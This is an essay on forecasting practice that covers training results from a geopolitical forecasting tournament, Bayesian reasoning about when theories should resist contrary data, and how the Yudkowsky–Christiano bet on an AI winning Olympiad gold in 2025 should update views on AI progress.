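Tetlock later helped run a much larger experiment with a more favorable result. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, sponsored a forecasting tournament among five university groups. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the winning group's methods. In the first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, the group randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but could see how others' forecasts were distributed, and some worked in teams. About 1,600 people started in these nine conditions, and all were required to have at least a bachelor's degree.

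Each training module took about 45 minutes. The scenario module taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against expecting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The probability module taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and extend trends, and to watch for overconfidence and base-rate neglect.

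Scenario training beat no training (*t* = 3.25), and probability training beat scenario training (*t* = 2.23), where *t* is the gap between two groups divided by its standard error. The second result is less secure than the first, because a gap that large would appear in about 2.6% of such experiments even if the two kinds of training were equally good.

The Brier scores below come from questions that stayed open for at least a month. They use Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2, where lower is better.

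| Working arrangement | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
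| Team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Team | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Most of the benefit of scenario training came early. Averaged over the three working arrangements, it lowered scores by about 9% in the first week, but by only about 1% in the middle period and 2% in the last week. Probability training lowered scores by 11% to 14% in all three periods. Perhaps imagining possibilities helps most before much news has arrived, but this is a guess from rounded averages, and Mellers and colleagues didn't test whether the benefit of scenario training faded.

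The gains were also small compared with the effect of collaboration. By the last week, untrained people in teams scored better (0.22) than people with either kind of training who worked alone (0.29).

The two studies that Tetlock took part in conflict less than they seem to. The Canadian exercise required experts to assign probabilities to many detailed branches. The tournament module taught forecasters a way of thinking and warned them about the error the Canadian experts had made, but they then gave ordinary forecasts. The tournament forecasters also saw their Brier scores and could revise their forecasts. Any of these differences could explain their better result.

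Mellers and colleagues can't say which part of the module helped, because no group learned to imagine futures without also hearing the warnings. The entire benefit could have come from the warnings against predicting too much change and giving probabilities that add up to an impossible total, which are lessons in probability. Testing this would require giving one group the warnings alone.

The group dropped scenario training in the second year and kept the methods that had worked best. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, a later analysis of four years of the project found an improvement of about 10% from both kinds of training. That fits the first week of the first year fairly well. But in the second year volunteers had either probability training or none, so the analysis can't have compared the two modules directly in every year.

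Training in base rates can make forecasts worse on individual questions. One such question was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without incident. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, which correspond to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. A well-calibrated forecaster will regularly get scores like this, since events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven. Somebody who had imagined the stabbing in advance might have done better on this question, but would probably have done worse on the many questions where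 nothing happened.

### Confidence and longer horizons

Businesses often use scenarios to make managers less sure of their forecasts rather than to estimate probabilities. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that people who built several scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which should be an improvement, since people's ranges are usually too narrow. But Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found in 1996 that reading scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts. These results are compatible, because someone can widen a range and also feel surer that the answer lies inside it.

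A 2015 study by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues tested this with experts judging long-range investments. Experts thought better of an investment after seeing a scenario in which it did well, and worse of it after seeing one in which it did badly. Using several scenarios didn't raise or lower their confidence overall, but it did make them more interested in flexible options. Whoever chooses the scenarios may therefore influence the decision even without assigning them probabilities.

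In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose combining scenarios with judgments of how likely each one is. The experiments suggest some precautions for doing this. A forecaster can estimate the probability of the overall outcome before writing any scenarios, then describe the alternatives in as much detail as the favored future. If the probabilities of the separate scenarios add up to more than the first estimate, the forecaster should check for overlaps between scenarios and for possibilities the first estimate missed before changing either number.

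None of these studies tested whether forecasts of events ten or more years away were more accurate with scenarios than without them. The main forecasts in *Expert Political Judgment* looked one, three or five years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues later scored some forecasts over ten and twenty-five years, but they tested the value of expertise, not of scenarios. The investment study concerned the distant future but measured what experts thought, not whether they were right.

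The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for longer than 418. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organizers also chose questions for which a reasonable answer would be between 10% and 90%. Forecasters of transformative technology often have to deal with much smaller probabilities, as the analysts in Istanbul did. Over thirty years, an outcome can come about in more ways than anyone will think of unprompted, so forecasters have more to gain from imagining them. They also have more chances to overcount, and they get no scores in the meantime that would show them the mistake.

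## When is it reasonable for a strong theory to resist contrary data?

A forecaster who is 95% sure of a theory can see a result that favors its rival and rightly remain 94% sure. Whether such a small change is reasonable depends on how likely the result was if the theory is true.

A forecaster who is 95% sure of a theory puts the odds at 19 to 1 in its favor. If a result had a 50% chance under the theory and a 60% chance under its only rival, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.6, so the odds fall to 15.8 to 1 and the forecaster should be 94% sure. If the result had only a 10% chance under the theory, the odds would fall to about 3.2 to 1, and the forecaster should be 76% sure.

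| Chance of the result under the theory | Chance under the rival | Belief if the result occurs | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 60% | 94% | 96% |
| 10% | 60% | 76% | 98% |

In the first row, the theory and its rival make the same near-term prediction, so near-term results can't count for or against the theory. Its defenders can reasonably discount a bad year, as long as they don't treat a good year as evidence for it.

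In each row, the two possible final beliefs average exactly 95% when weighted by how likely each is. Nobody who follows Bayes' rule can expect every possible result to make them more confident.

Small surprises also add up. Ten independent results like the one in the second row would lower the forecaster's confidence from 95% to 75%, and seventeen would lower it below 50%. A forecaster who correctly treats each result as nearly irrelevant still makes a mistake by returning to 95% after each one.

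### Blaming another assumption

The physicist Pierre Duhem and later the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that scientists can't test a theory by itself, because they need other assumptions, usually called auxiliary assumptions, to get a prediction out of it. A failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of those assumptions is wrong, but not which.

Bayes' rule can show how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in a theory and how much it should lower confidence in the assumptions used to test it. Suppose a biologist is 90% sure that blocking a certain protein slows aging, and 60% sure that the dose in a trial is high enough to block it. If both are right, the trial will certainly show a benefit, but it shows none. Before the trial, the chance that the theory was right and the dose too low was 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, and the chance that the theory was wrong was 10%. If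 a failure was equally likely in all these cases, the probability of the theory falls from 90% to 36/46, or 78%. The probability that the dose was high enough falls from 60% to 13%.

So the biologist may reasonably blame the dose, but must then expect a higher dose to work. If a trial with an undoubtedly adequate dose also fails, only the theory is left to blame.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists protect a research program's central claims by adjusting the assumptions around them. He judged a program by how these adjustments turn out over many years. He called it progressive if they lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures after the fact.

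The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice defended Newton's theory against contrary data by proposing an unseen planet. When Uranus strayed from the orbit the theory implied, he calculated where a planet pulling on it would be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that position. He later proposed another planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever confirmed one, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity. Both proposals were reasonable because astronomers could check them by looking at a particular part of the sky.

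Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating program, and he accepted that such a program can recover. A forecaster whose theory concerns the 2050s could use this to postpone judgment for decades.

### What experts do when events surprise them

Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, described earlier, compared how much they changed their minds after a surprise with how much Bayes' rule required, given their own earlier answers. According to Collins, foxes moved about 59% of the required amount. Hedgehogs, the experts with one big idea, moved about 19%, and in some exercises moved in the wrong direction. If an expert should have dropped from 95% to 76%, moving 59% of the way would mean stopping at about 84%, and moving 19% at about 91%.

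These experts can't claim that their theories made no prediction, because Tetlock held them to probabilities they had stated themselves. They could say they answered carelessly, since, as Collins notes, they were filling in a survey and probably answered many questions off the top of their heads. That may explain part of the shortfall, but not obviously why it was so much larger for hedgehogs than for foxes.

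Collins also reports that experts almost always calculated the odds as if their own view of the world were correct, much like a forecaster who answers only from the mainline. Such experts will be surprised too often. They also can't work out how much a surprise should count against their view unless they ask how probable the event would be if they were wrong, because without that probability they have no likelihood ratio.

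### "It almost happened" and other defenses

CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists three defenses from Tetlock's book. Experts whose forecasts failed said that they were wrong only about the timing, that the event had almost happened, or that they had been unlucky. Each of these defenses is sometimes true.

A near miss can be evidence. A forecaster who expected Quebec to vote for sovereignty in 1995 should have lost less confidence after the narrow defeat than after a landslide. But by the same reasoning, someone who had expected an easy win for Canada should have lost some confidence, despite getting the outcome right.

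Experts seldom applied the defense this evenly. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts rejected claims that history had nearly gone differently when those claims undermined their preferred account of the past. They accepted such claims when they could use them to say they had almost been right. Both tendencies were stronger in experts with a greater need for simple, settled answers. Collins says that almost nobody in the later book argued that a *rival's* failed prediction should be excused because it had nearly come true.

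A forecaster can reasonably say that only the timing of a prediction is wrong if they gave a wide range of dates at the start and count each passing year as evidence against the theory. Suppose a theory implies that a technology will arrive within twenty years, with every year equally likely, and the rival theory implies that it won't. A forecaster who starts out 80% sure of the theory should be 67% sure after ten years without the technology and 29% sure after eighteen. If the forecaster moves the whole range later each year, no delay can ever refute the theory.

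Bad luck is a good explanation for a few misses. Someone who makes ten independent forecasts at 90% should expect one to fail. The chance that four or more fail is only about 1%, so if that happens, overconfidence is a better explanation than luck.

Some experts told Tetlock that they had made "the right mistake", because it was better to be safe than sorry. That can justify a precaution, such as buying fire insurance, but it can't justify giving a fire a high probability. When Tetlock adjusted his scoring to allow for near misses and cautious mistakes, hedgehogs still did worse than foxes.

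Others said that his questions covered too short a period and that the long-run trends they had identified would prove them right. Collins makes the good point that the hedgehogs held opposing ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about the long run. The defense could therefore be sound for one theory, but not for hedgehogs as a group.

Tetlock first became interested in such excuses during the 1980s. According to the account accompanying his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the Soviet Union eventually collapsed, advisers on both sides rationalized their wrong predictions. Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that people would have drawn the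 same lesson whatever happened.

### When the same evidence pushes people apart

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that two people can read the same results and end up disagreeing more without either of them reasoning badly.

In the simplest example, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. Without either making an error of reasoning, the one who believes Smith is playing white concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the one who believes Smith is playing black concludes the opposite.

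Jern and colleagues also describe two doctors who disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. High cholesterol is most likely if the patient has disease 1 and low blood sugar, or disease 2 and high blood sugar. In a version with invented numbers, the chance of high cholesterol is 80% in those two cases and 20% otherwise. Doctor A gives disease 1 a 60% chance and is 90% sure that blood sugar is low. Doctor B gives disease 1 a 40% chance and is 90% sure that blood sugar is high. If a test then shows high cholesterol, Bayes' rule raises A's probability for disease 1 to 81% and lowers B's to 19%.

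The doctors can resolve most of this disagreement by measuring the patient's blood sugar. If it is low, both must treat high cholesterol as evidence for disease 1, and they end up at 86% and 73%. Likewise, forecasters whose views diverge after the same news should look for the background assumption that makes them interpret it differently, since that is often easier to check than their theories.

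If two people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, they must update their beliefs in the same direction. They can update in opposite directions only if they disagree about something else that affects the evidence.

Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it didn't, and both groups became surer of their original views. The psychologists attributed this to biased thinking. But perhaps each group assumed that researchers tend to get results that match their own beliefs, and that most researchers disagreed with the group. Each group would then see the unwelcome result as a product of bias and the welcome one as a discovery made despite it. This explanation shows only that the participants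 could have been rational.

This can excuse only so much. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian models can't make *predictable* polarization rational, because they require your present opinion to match your estimate of your future rational opinion. The doctors meet this requirement, since a normal cholesterol test would have lowered A to 35% and raised B to 65%. Two camps of forecasters violate it if each can predict that next year's results, whatever they are, will make that camp more confident. Dorst, however, rejects the standard assumptions and argues that predictable polarization can be rational.

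### Reading unwelcome evidence more closely

People also polarize because they look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike. Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), distinguishes this from dogmatism. A dogmatist reasons that the theory is true, so any evidence against it must be misleading and can be ignored. The dogmatist's beliefs then depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. If two equally reliable authorities disagree, the dogmatist will side with whichever one they consulted first.

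Kelly is more sympathetic to people who read an unwelcome study closely and find a real flaw in it, since the flaw is just as serious whatever made them look for it. He says the same about looking for other explanations. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbor, someone who believes in deterrence may look no further, while a skeptic may look for another cause and find one. Once a plausible alternative is available, the figures support deterrence less.

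Scientists treat evidence unevenly too. They put much more effort into explaining anomalies than into finding new explanations for what an accepted theory already covers, and Kelly doesn't think this is unreasonable.

Favorable studies have flaws too, but nobody has been looking for them. Suppose a forecaster has ten favorable studies and ten unfavorable ones, checks only the unfavorable ones, and finds that four are worthless. The count then appears to be ten in favor and six against, but if flaws are equally common on both sides, it should be about six to six. Kelly concludes that anyone who knows about this tendency to scrutinize unfavorable evidence more closely ought to be less confident of beliefs that have probably benefited from it. This applies especially to forecasters who have defended one theory for many years, since they have had the most practice at finding fault with the evidence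 against it.

### Why conservation of energy outweighs a surprising report

It is reasonable to keep some theories despite almost any single report against them. If an inventor claims to have a machine that produces more energy than it uses, physicists don't need to find the mistake before they reject the claim. Suppose they give such a machine one chance in a billion of working, and the inventor's report is a thousand times more likely if the machine works than if it doesn't. After the report, the chance that it works is still only about one in a million.

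Physicists once had a serious reason to doubt conservation of energy. In one kind of radioactive decay, the emitted electrons carried less energy than the atoms had lost. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy might not be conserved in each individual decay. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an unseen particle was carrying away the missing energy. Physicists detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956. Until then, Pauli's proposal could have been mistaken for an excuse, but it had implications that physicists could test.

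It is reasonable to hold on to conservation of energy despite contrary data because the theory has passed a huge number of exact tests, in engines, chemical reactions and stars, and could have failed any of them. Kelly suggests that an accepted theory in a mature science may have a standing that no individual's view of the world has. A forecaster's theory of technological change has usually passed far fewer tests, and much less exact ones.

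Conservation of energy, like Vaniver's rule that apples sold will equal apples bought, leaves most questions about the future open. It rules out perpetual-motion machines, but it doesn't help predict when fusion power will become cheap.

Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011) summarizes a related defense of hedgehogs by the economist John Cochrane. People know about economic theories and anticipate one another's actions, and he thought that trying to capture all of this produces a hopeless muddle, so he preferred to reason from principles. For example, an economist can be confident that holding rents far below the market level will cause shortages, without knowing which cities will do so. This is a good defense of conditional predictions, but Tetlock mostly asked which events would happen, and it doesn't justify confidence about that.

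Strong theories may also be more useful to a group than to the individuals who hold them. Collins reports that when Tetlock averaged the hedgehogs' forecasts, the result was about as accurate as the foxes' average. It beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors partly canceled out. The foxes' average beat only about 70% of foxes.

### Must a theory prove itself on familiar cases first?

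In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about when people should trust a new theory. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to do AI research would improve itself very quickly and surpass people. He supported this with his own ideas about how intelligence builds on itself. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Hanson said that he relied most on abstractions from the study of economic growth.

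Hanson thought that inventing theories is far too easy, so forecasters should test a new one on nearby cases, where they know a lot, before applying it to distant ones. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets could forecast the far future. He said yes, but advised anyone who doubted them to test them on subjects where many similar forecasts could be checked quickly.

By "near" Hanson meant well understood, and the planets' movements fit that description because astronomers had measured them very precisely. This weakens the objection, made by a reader of his blog Overcoming Bias, that Newton and Einstein had found it easier to test their theories far away and apply them nearby.

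Yudkowsky offered a better counterexample by asking how anyone could have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only ideas testable before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to predict them decently. Hanson's rule would therefore leave forecasters unprepared for some of the largest changes, although it would also protect them from many bad theories.

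Yudkowsky also argued that several theories can fit the same past equally well. The speed of computer chips had doubled about every eighteen months. This fits both the hypothesis that speed doubles every eighteen calendar months and the hypothesis that it doubles with every eighteen months of thinking and experimenting by researchers, because human researchers have always worked at the same pace.

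The two hypotheses separate if the researchers become software running on their own chips. The first doubling still takes eighteen months, but then the researchers think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months and the third four and a half. These periods add up to only 36 months. Yudkowsky wrote the continuous version as an equation, with *t* for calendar time and *y* for the time the researchers experience:

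d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

Here *y* becomes infinite at the finite time *C*, which is about 26 months away with an eighteen-month doubling time. Yudkowsky said that the setup was unrealistic and that physics rules out infinite computation, so the equation isn't a forecast. But it shows that two hypotheses with identical track records can make vastly different predictions about the future.

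Hanson replied that a theory doesn't become trustworthy just because the tested ones don't extend far enough. He compared such arguments to a business plan that lists many possible models of demand, where the company loses its million-dollar investment in half of them and makes billions in the other half. Investors should ignore that proportion and look at how few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions.

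Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson applied the same standard to himself. Hanson's 1998 model of an economy with machine workers made labor cheaper but, as Yudkowsky read it, left out minds that think faster than people. Hanson answered that simple growth models use a single quantity of labor, which covers the number of workers and their speed, hours and training. Yudkowsky didn't accept that numbers and speed are interchangeable. He argued that a hundred times as many researchers can't do in one year what the original group could do in a hundred.

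Each had found a real weakness in the other's method. Growth models had been tested only in economies where people did the thinking, so their good record didn't show that they would work once people no longer did. But if the past fits several theories equally well, it gives nobody a reason to be 95% sure of one of them. That confidence would have to come from an argument about causes, and an untested one deserves much less trust than conservation of energy. A forecaster relying on such an argument should start at a lower probability and give way sooner to contrary data.

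Yudkowsky accepted some risk of being wrong. He didn't believe anyone could calculate the course of an AI takeoff, but he listed developments that his analysis ruled out. In one, programmers push an AI smoothly up to and slightly beyond the level of a very smart person, and it keeps improving smoothly without understanding its own workings. He also thought it unlikely that programmers would get an AI smoothly to average human ability, and said that if they did, it would count against him "to some degree". Readers could have calculated that degree if he had stated how probable the outcome was under his own theory and under Hanson's.

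## What happened when rival theories of AI progress met the results?

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano each gave a probability that an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano said 8%. Two AI systems reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. The result favored Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of two, and it was weak evidence about their main disagreement, whether AI will advance in jumps.

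### Three theories and what they rule out

The guide to the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* summarizes Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI. He expected that when somebody worked it out, the result would take people by surprise and quickly become powerful enough to save or destroy the world. Christiano thought that companies essentially had the technology already, in language models such as GPT-3. He expected them to make it steadily more capable over the coming decades by using more computing power, and its effects to grow gradually and predictably.

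Christiano based this on two regularities. Giant jumps are rare when many people are working on a problem and making steady progress. And when solving a problem is worth a lot of money, many people work on it. He thought jumps were possible but became less likely as the stakes and the number of competitors rose. Major AI applications that came from a clever insight in a field few people were working in would seriously challenge his view.

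Yudkowsky's theory rules out less in the near term, because he thinks most of the future is hard to predict. But he listed some events he considered likelier on Christiano's view than on his own. One was the world economy doubling within a four-year period before AI ends the world. Another was somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single model, though Christiano also didn't expect that before the main danger from AI had passed.

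The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed a third theory in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, adopting those products, and changing organizations to make good use of them. The later stages are slow. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and way of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, even if the methods improve quickly.

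Rapid progress on benchmarks therefore doesn't contradict their theory, but AI taking over much of the economy within a few years would. Their prediction about ability is easier to test. They doubted that AI would do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

### Why the two sides struggled to find a bet

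Christiano repeatedly offered to bet on any event Yudkowsky named, preferably one about AI. The two spent a long time looking for one in their 2021 conversation. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to find a future event that Christiano would have strong opinions about. Whenever he tried, Christiano told him that present conditions were too different from the ones Christiano's theory was about. Yudkowsky admitted that his own theory made it just as hard to find an event to bet on.

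On machine translation, Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English and talk with them almost seamlessly through a translation program. Christiano's median forecast was real-time translation about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He expected Google to have a large lead and translation to bring in little revenue. Yudkowsky also expected good translation that might not be very profitable, so the two agreed again.

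They did seem to disagree about who would make the breakthrough. Yudkowsky guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide were working on translation, most of them making small changes to existing methods, so an outsider with a new idea might overtake them. Christiano gave more weight to Google doing it in a boring way, with a big language model and a lot of fine-tuning. But Yudkowsky's theory was also consistent with people continuing to miss the better idea for years.

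Christiano then asked why such surprises would be so much more likely for transformative AI than for translation. If Yudkowsky gave a 50% chance that an unexpected idea would overtake the leaders in transformative AI but less than 10% for translation, he needed to explain the difference. If he gave similar chances for both, they could test his theory on translation and many other fields. This was a good way to get near-term predictions from a theory about the distant future, but they moved on without agreeing on any numbers.

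Yudkowsky suggested arguing about the past instead, because both of them could check the details. As he understood Christiano's theory, the software industry of 1980 to 2000 had already refuted it, since small teams often beat large corporations. He also pointed to human evolution, in which one species pulled far ahead of all the others. Christiano replied that companies can copy a competitor's success or raise money for a larger project, and evolution can't. This argument made no more progress than the one about the future, because they disagreed about which cases were relevant.

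### One result, two readings

During the same conversation, researchers published EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky wrote that if the claims were true, the result looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of present-day AI, but Paul Christiano was not very surprised.

Yudkowsky and Christiano first had to decide how big EfficientZero's improvement was. Its scores were 2.7 or 2.8 times the previous best, depending on the average used. Yudkowsky considered that comparison meaningless, because points in a game don't measure progress in AI. He wanted to know how much more play an older system would need to reach the same score, and Christiano agreed that this was the natural measure. One outside estimate was that the most efficient version of MuZero, the DeepMind system that EfficientZero was built on, would need about four times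 as much.

Christiano then compared this with the earlier rate of progress. He guessed that the best algorithms had already improved about fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold improvement was not far off the trend. The benchmark was only about two years old, and the previous record belonged to a small academic group. MuZero's developers hadn't been concentrating on the benchmark. Simply combining the two existing approaches would probably have beaten the record.

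He also said that big progress would have surprised him more if DeepMind had recently made a similar effort to improve on this benchmark and failed. In that case, he would have given a new project of the same size only a 10% to 20% chance of making such progress.

Yudkowsky objected that if progress can jump in neglected fields, the last step to AGI could come from a neglected field too. Christiano acknowledged that he was assuming it would not. He expected any work close to transformative AI to attract far more investment than language models did in 2021, and those were already far less neglected than Atari games. Richard Ngo countered that DeepMind seemed to regard both Atari games and learning from little data as steps toward AGI, which would mean a leading company had neglected something it thought important. Christiano answered that learning a game in two hours was not a very interesting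 test.

Yudkowsky then argued that if a jump on an unprofitable benchmark doesn't count against Christiano's theory, smooth progress on unprofitable benchmarks shouldn't count in its favor. He is right about the part of the theory that concerns profit. But Christiano also held that progress tends to be gradual on problems many people work on. That claim applies whether or not there is a profit, so smooth progress on an unprofitable benchmark that many people work on supports it.

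Christiano's best reply was that Yudkowsky couldn't gain much by pointing to isolated events that Christiano had given a 10% chance, unless Yudkowsky could give them a higher chance without losing as much on the other 90%. If Christiano expects a jump on 10% of benchmarks each year and Yudkowsky expects one on 20%, each jump doubles the odds in favor of Yudkowsky's theory, while each benchmark without a jump multiplies them by 0.8/0.9, a reduction of about 11%. If ten independent benchmarks produce one jump, the odds are multiplied by 2 × (0.8/0.9)⁹, or about 0.69, so the year as a whole favors Christiano even though its most striking result favors Yudkowsky. With two jumps, the year favors Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.6.

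### The Olympiad forecasts

The disagreement about mathematics came up in comments on another of the dialogues. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be at all surprised by a run of headlines about AI proving theorems in 2023, followed by an Olympiad gold in 2024. Christiano's first reaction was to put the chance of a gold in 2024 at about 1%, and he soon put the chance of one by the end of 2025 at less than 4%.

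Then he looked through ten past Olympiad papers. He could imagine a very good theorem-proving program winning gold on two of them, and thought four more were difficult but possible. A contestant can sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems, and an easy paper might come up in any of the several years an AI would have to try. He raised his estimate to 8% but kept it at 4% for the harder task of solving the single hardest problem.

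*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms in February 2022. An AI built before the contest had to reach a gold-medal score under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky's original wording referred more loosely to the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". Yudkowsky had given a probability of "at least 16%", and Christiano invited him to name a higher figure, which would earn him more credit if he was right. Christiano later treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

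Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky expected an AI to win gold, so their bet mostly compared two doubtful forecasts, one of which gave the event half the probability that the other did. Christiano would have preferred a question on which he was near 50% and Yudkowsky made the surprising prediction. They had looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but couldn't find a clear disagreement that would be settled before AI transformed the world.

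### What the AI systems achieved in July 2025

The Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days. On July 19, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Two days later, Google announced the same score on the same five problems (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

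Google's result is better supported than OpenAI's. OpenAI had three former medalists grade its proofs, while the Olympiad's graders marked Google's and the contest's president confirmed the score. According to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), both companies said their systems worked from the ordinary problem statements and wrote proofs in natural language within the contest's time limits.

Shortly before the contest, Christiano had explained how he would judge such claims in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to solve enough problems completely, with no partial credit. It could generate many possible proofs as long as it chose one by itself. The developers had to settle on a system before they saw the problems, and they could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. He would accept a company's own grading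 if it was defensible. If a company made its attempt within a week and nothing suggested that it had adjusted its system after a failure, he would give it the benefit of the doubt.

Google, at least, met the terms under these rules. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), warned against simple comparisons between AI systems and students, because a team of students would also do much better if they could work on the same problem together and have their leader submit only the best answer. His warning matters for claims that an AI is as good at mathematics as a gold medalist, but less for the bet, because Christiano's rules allowed an AI to work on many proofs at once and choose between them.

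Commenters on Christiano's original post report that the market resolved "yes" and that Christiano confirmed the result. His other forecast, about the hardest problem, held up. He had defined the hardest problem as the sixth, with exceptions for certain combinations of subjects. In 2025 the sixth problem was in combinatorics, so no exception applied, and neither system solved it. Google's 2024 system had solved four problems but took longer than contestants are allowed.

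Christiano had already said that progress in mathematics over the previous four years was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He suspected that he had been biased. People tend to overestimate how hard the tasks in their own field are, and he had competed in the Olympiad. He may also have wanted to stay consistent with his initial claim that 2025 was out of reach. But because the field had moved so fast, he didn't think bias was the main reason for his low figure.

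### How far should one gold medal change anyone's mind?

A gold medal had a 16% probability under Yudkowsky's view and 8% under the rival view, so the success doubled the odds in favor of Yudkowsky's view. A failure had probabilities of 84% and 92%, so it would have cut those odds by only 9%.

| Belief in Yudkowsky's view beforehand | After a gold medal | If there had been none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
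| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 90% | 95% | 89% |

Christiano measured the same thing in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky's view would gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano's would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did. This was fair to both, because the larger gain was also much less likely. But the result could provide only weak evidence. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, his view would gain about a twentieth of a bit on average, so it would take around twenty independent questions of this kind to double its odds.

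Even doubling Yudkowsky's weight is too much if the two forecasts don't follow from the two theories. Christiano at first wrote that Yudkowsky should get twice his weight after a success, but stopped recommending this when a commenter objected that neither man had put much work into the question. One commenter would have raised Yudkowsky's weight by only about 5%. Christiano agreed that people wanted to compare two models of AI progress, but the bet compared a few hours' thought by each man.

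Suppose there is a 25% chance that Yudkowsky's theory really implies a 16% probability of success and Christiano's implies 8%, and that otherwise both imply 12%. The probability of success is then 13% under Yudkowsky's theory and 11% under Christiano's, so the likelihood ratio drops from 2 to about 1.2.

The question's subject, theorem proving, was a bigger problem than the numbers. Christiano's theory is about continuous progress in crowded fields, but few people had been working on theorem proving, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He wrote in advance that the result would therefore provide little evidence about continuous progress in crowded fields, and that he and Yudkowsky were both optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems.

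He did plan to change some of his other beliefs. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard" (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%. The second change multiplies the odds by 2.3, slightly more than the doubling he was willing to credit to Yudkowsky. To be consistent, he should also have lowered his hard takeoff probability from 30% to about 28% if no AI had won by the deadline. He added that he would update less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problem, which is what happened.

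### An easy paper

Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the AI systems solved were rated from 5 to 25, and only one other Olympiad since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below. The sixth problem was rated 50, a level that only two other problems had reached in that period.

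An AI at almost any level between these extremes would have scored 35 points. Google had announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30 in a US contest, so the ability to solve five easier ones was not new. Epoch AI thought the advance was in reliability, since each system had one chance to submit and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

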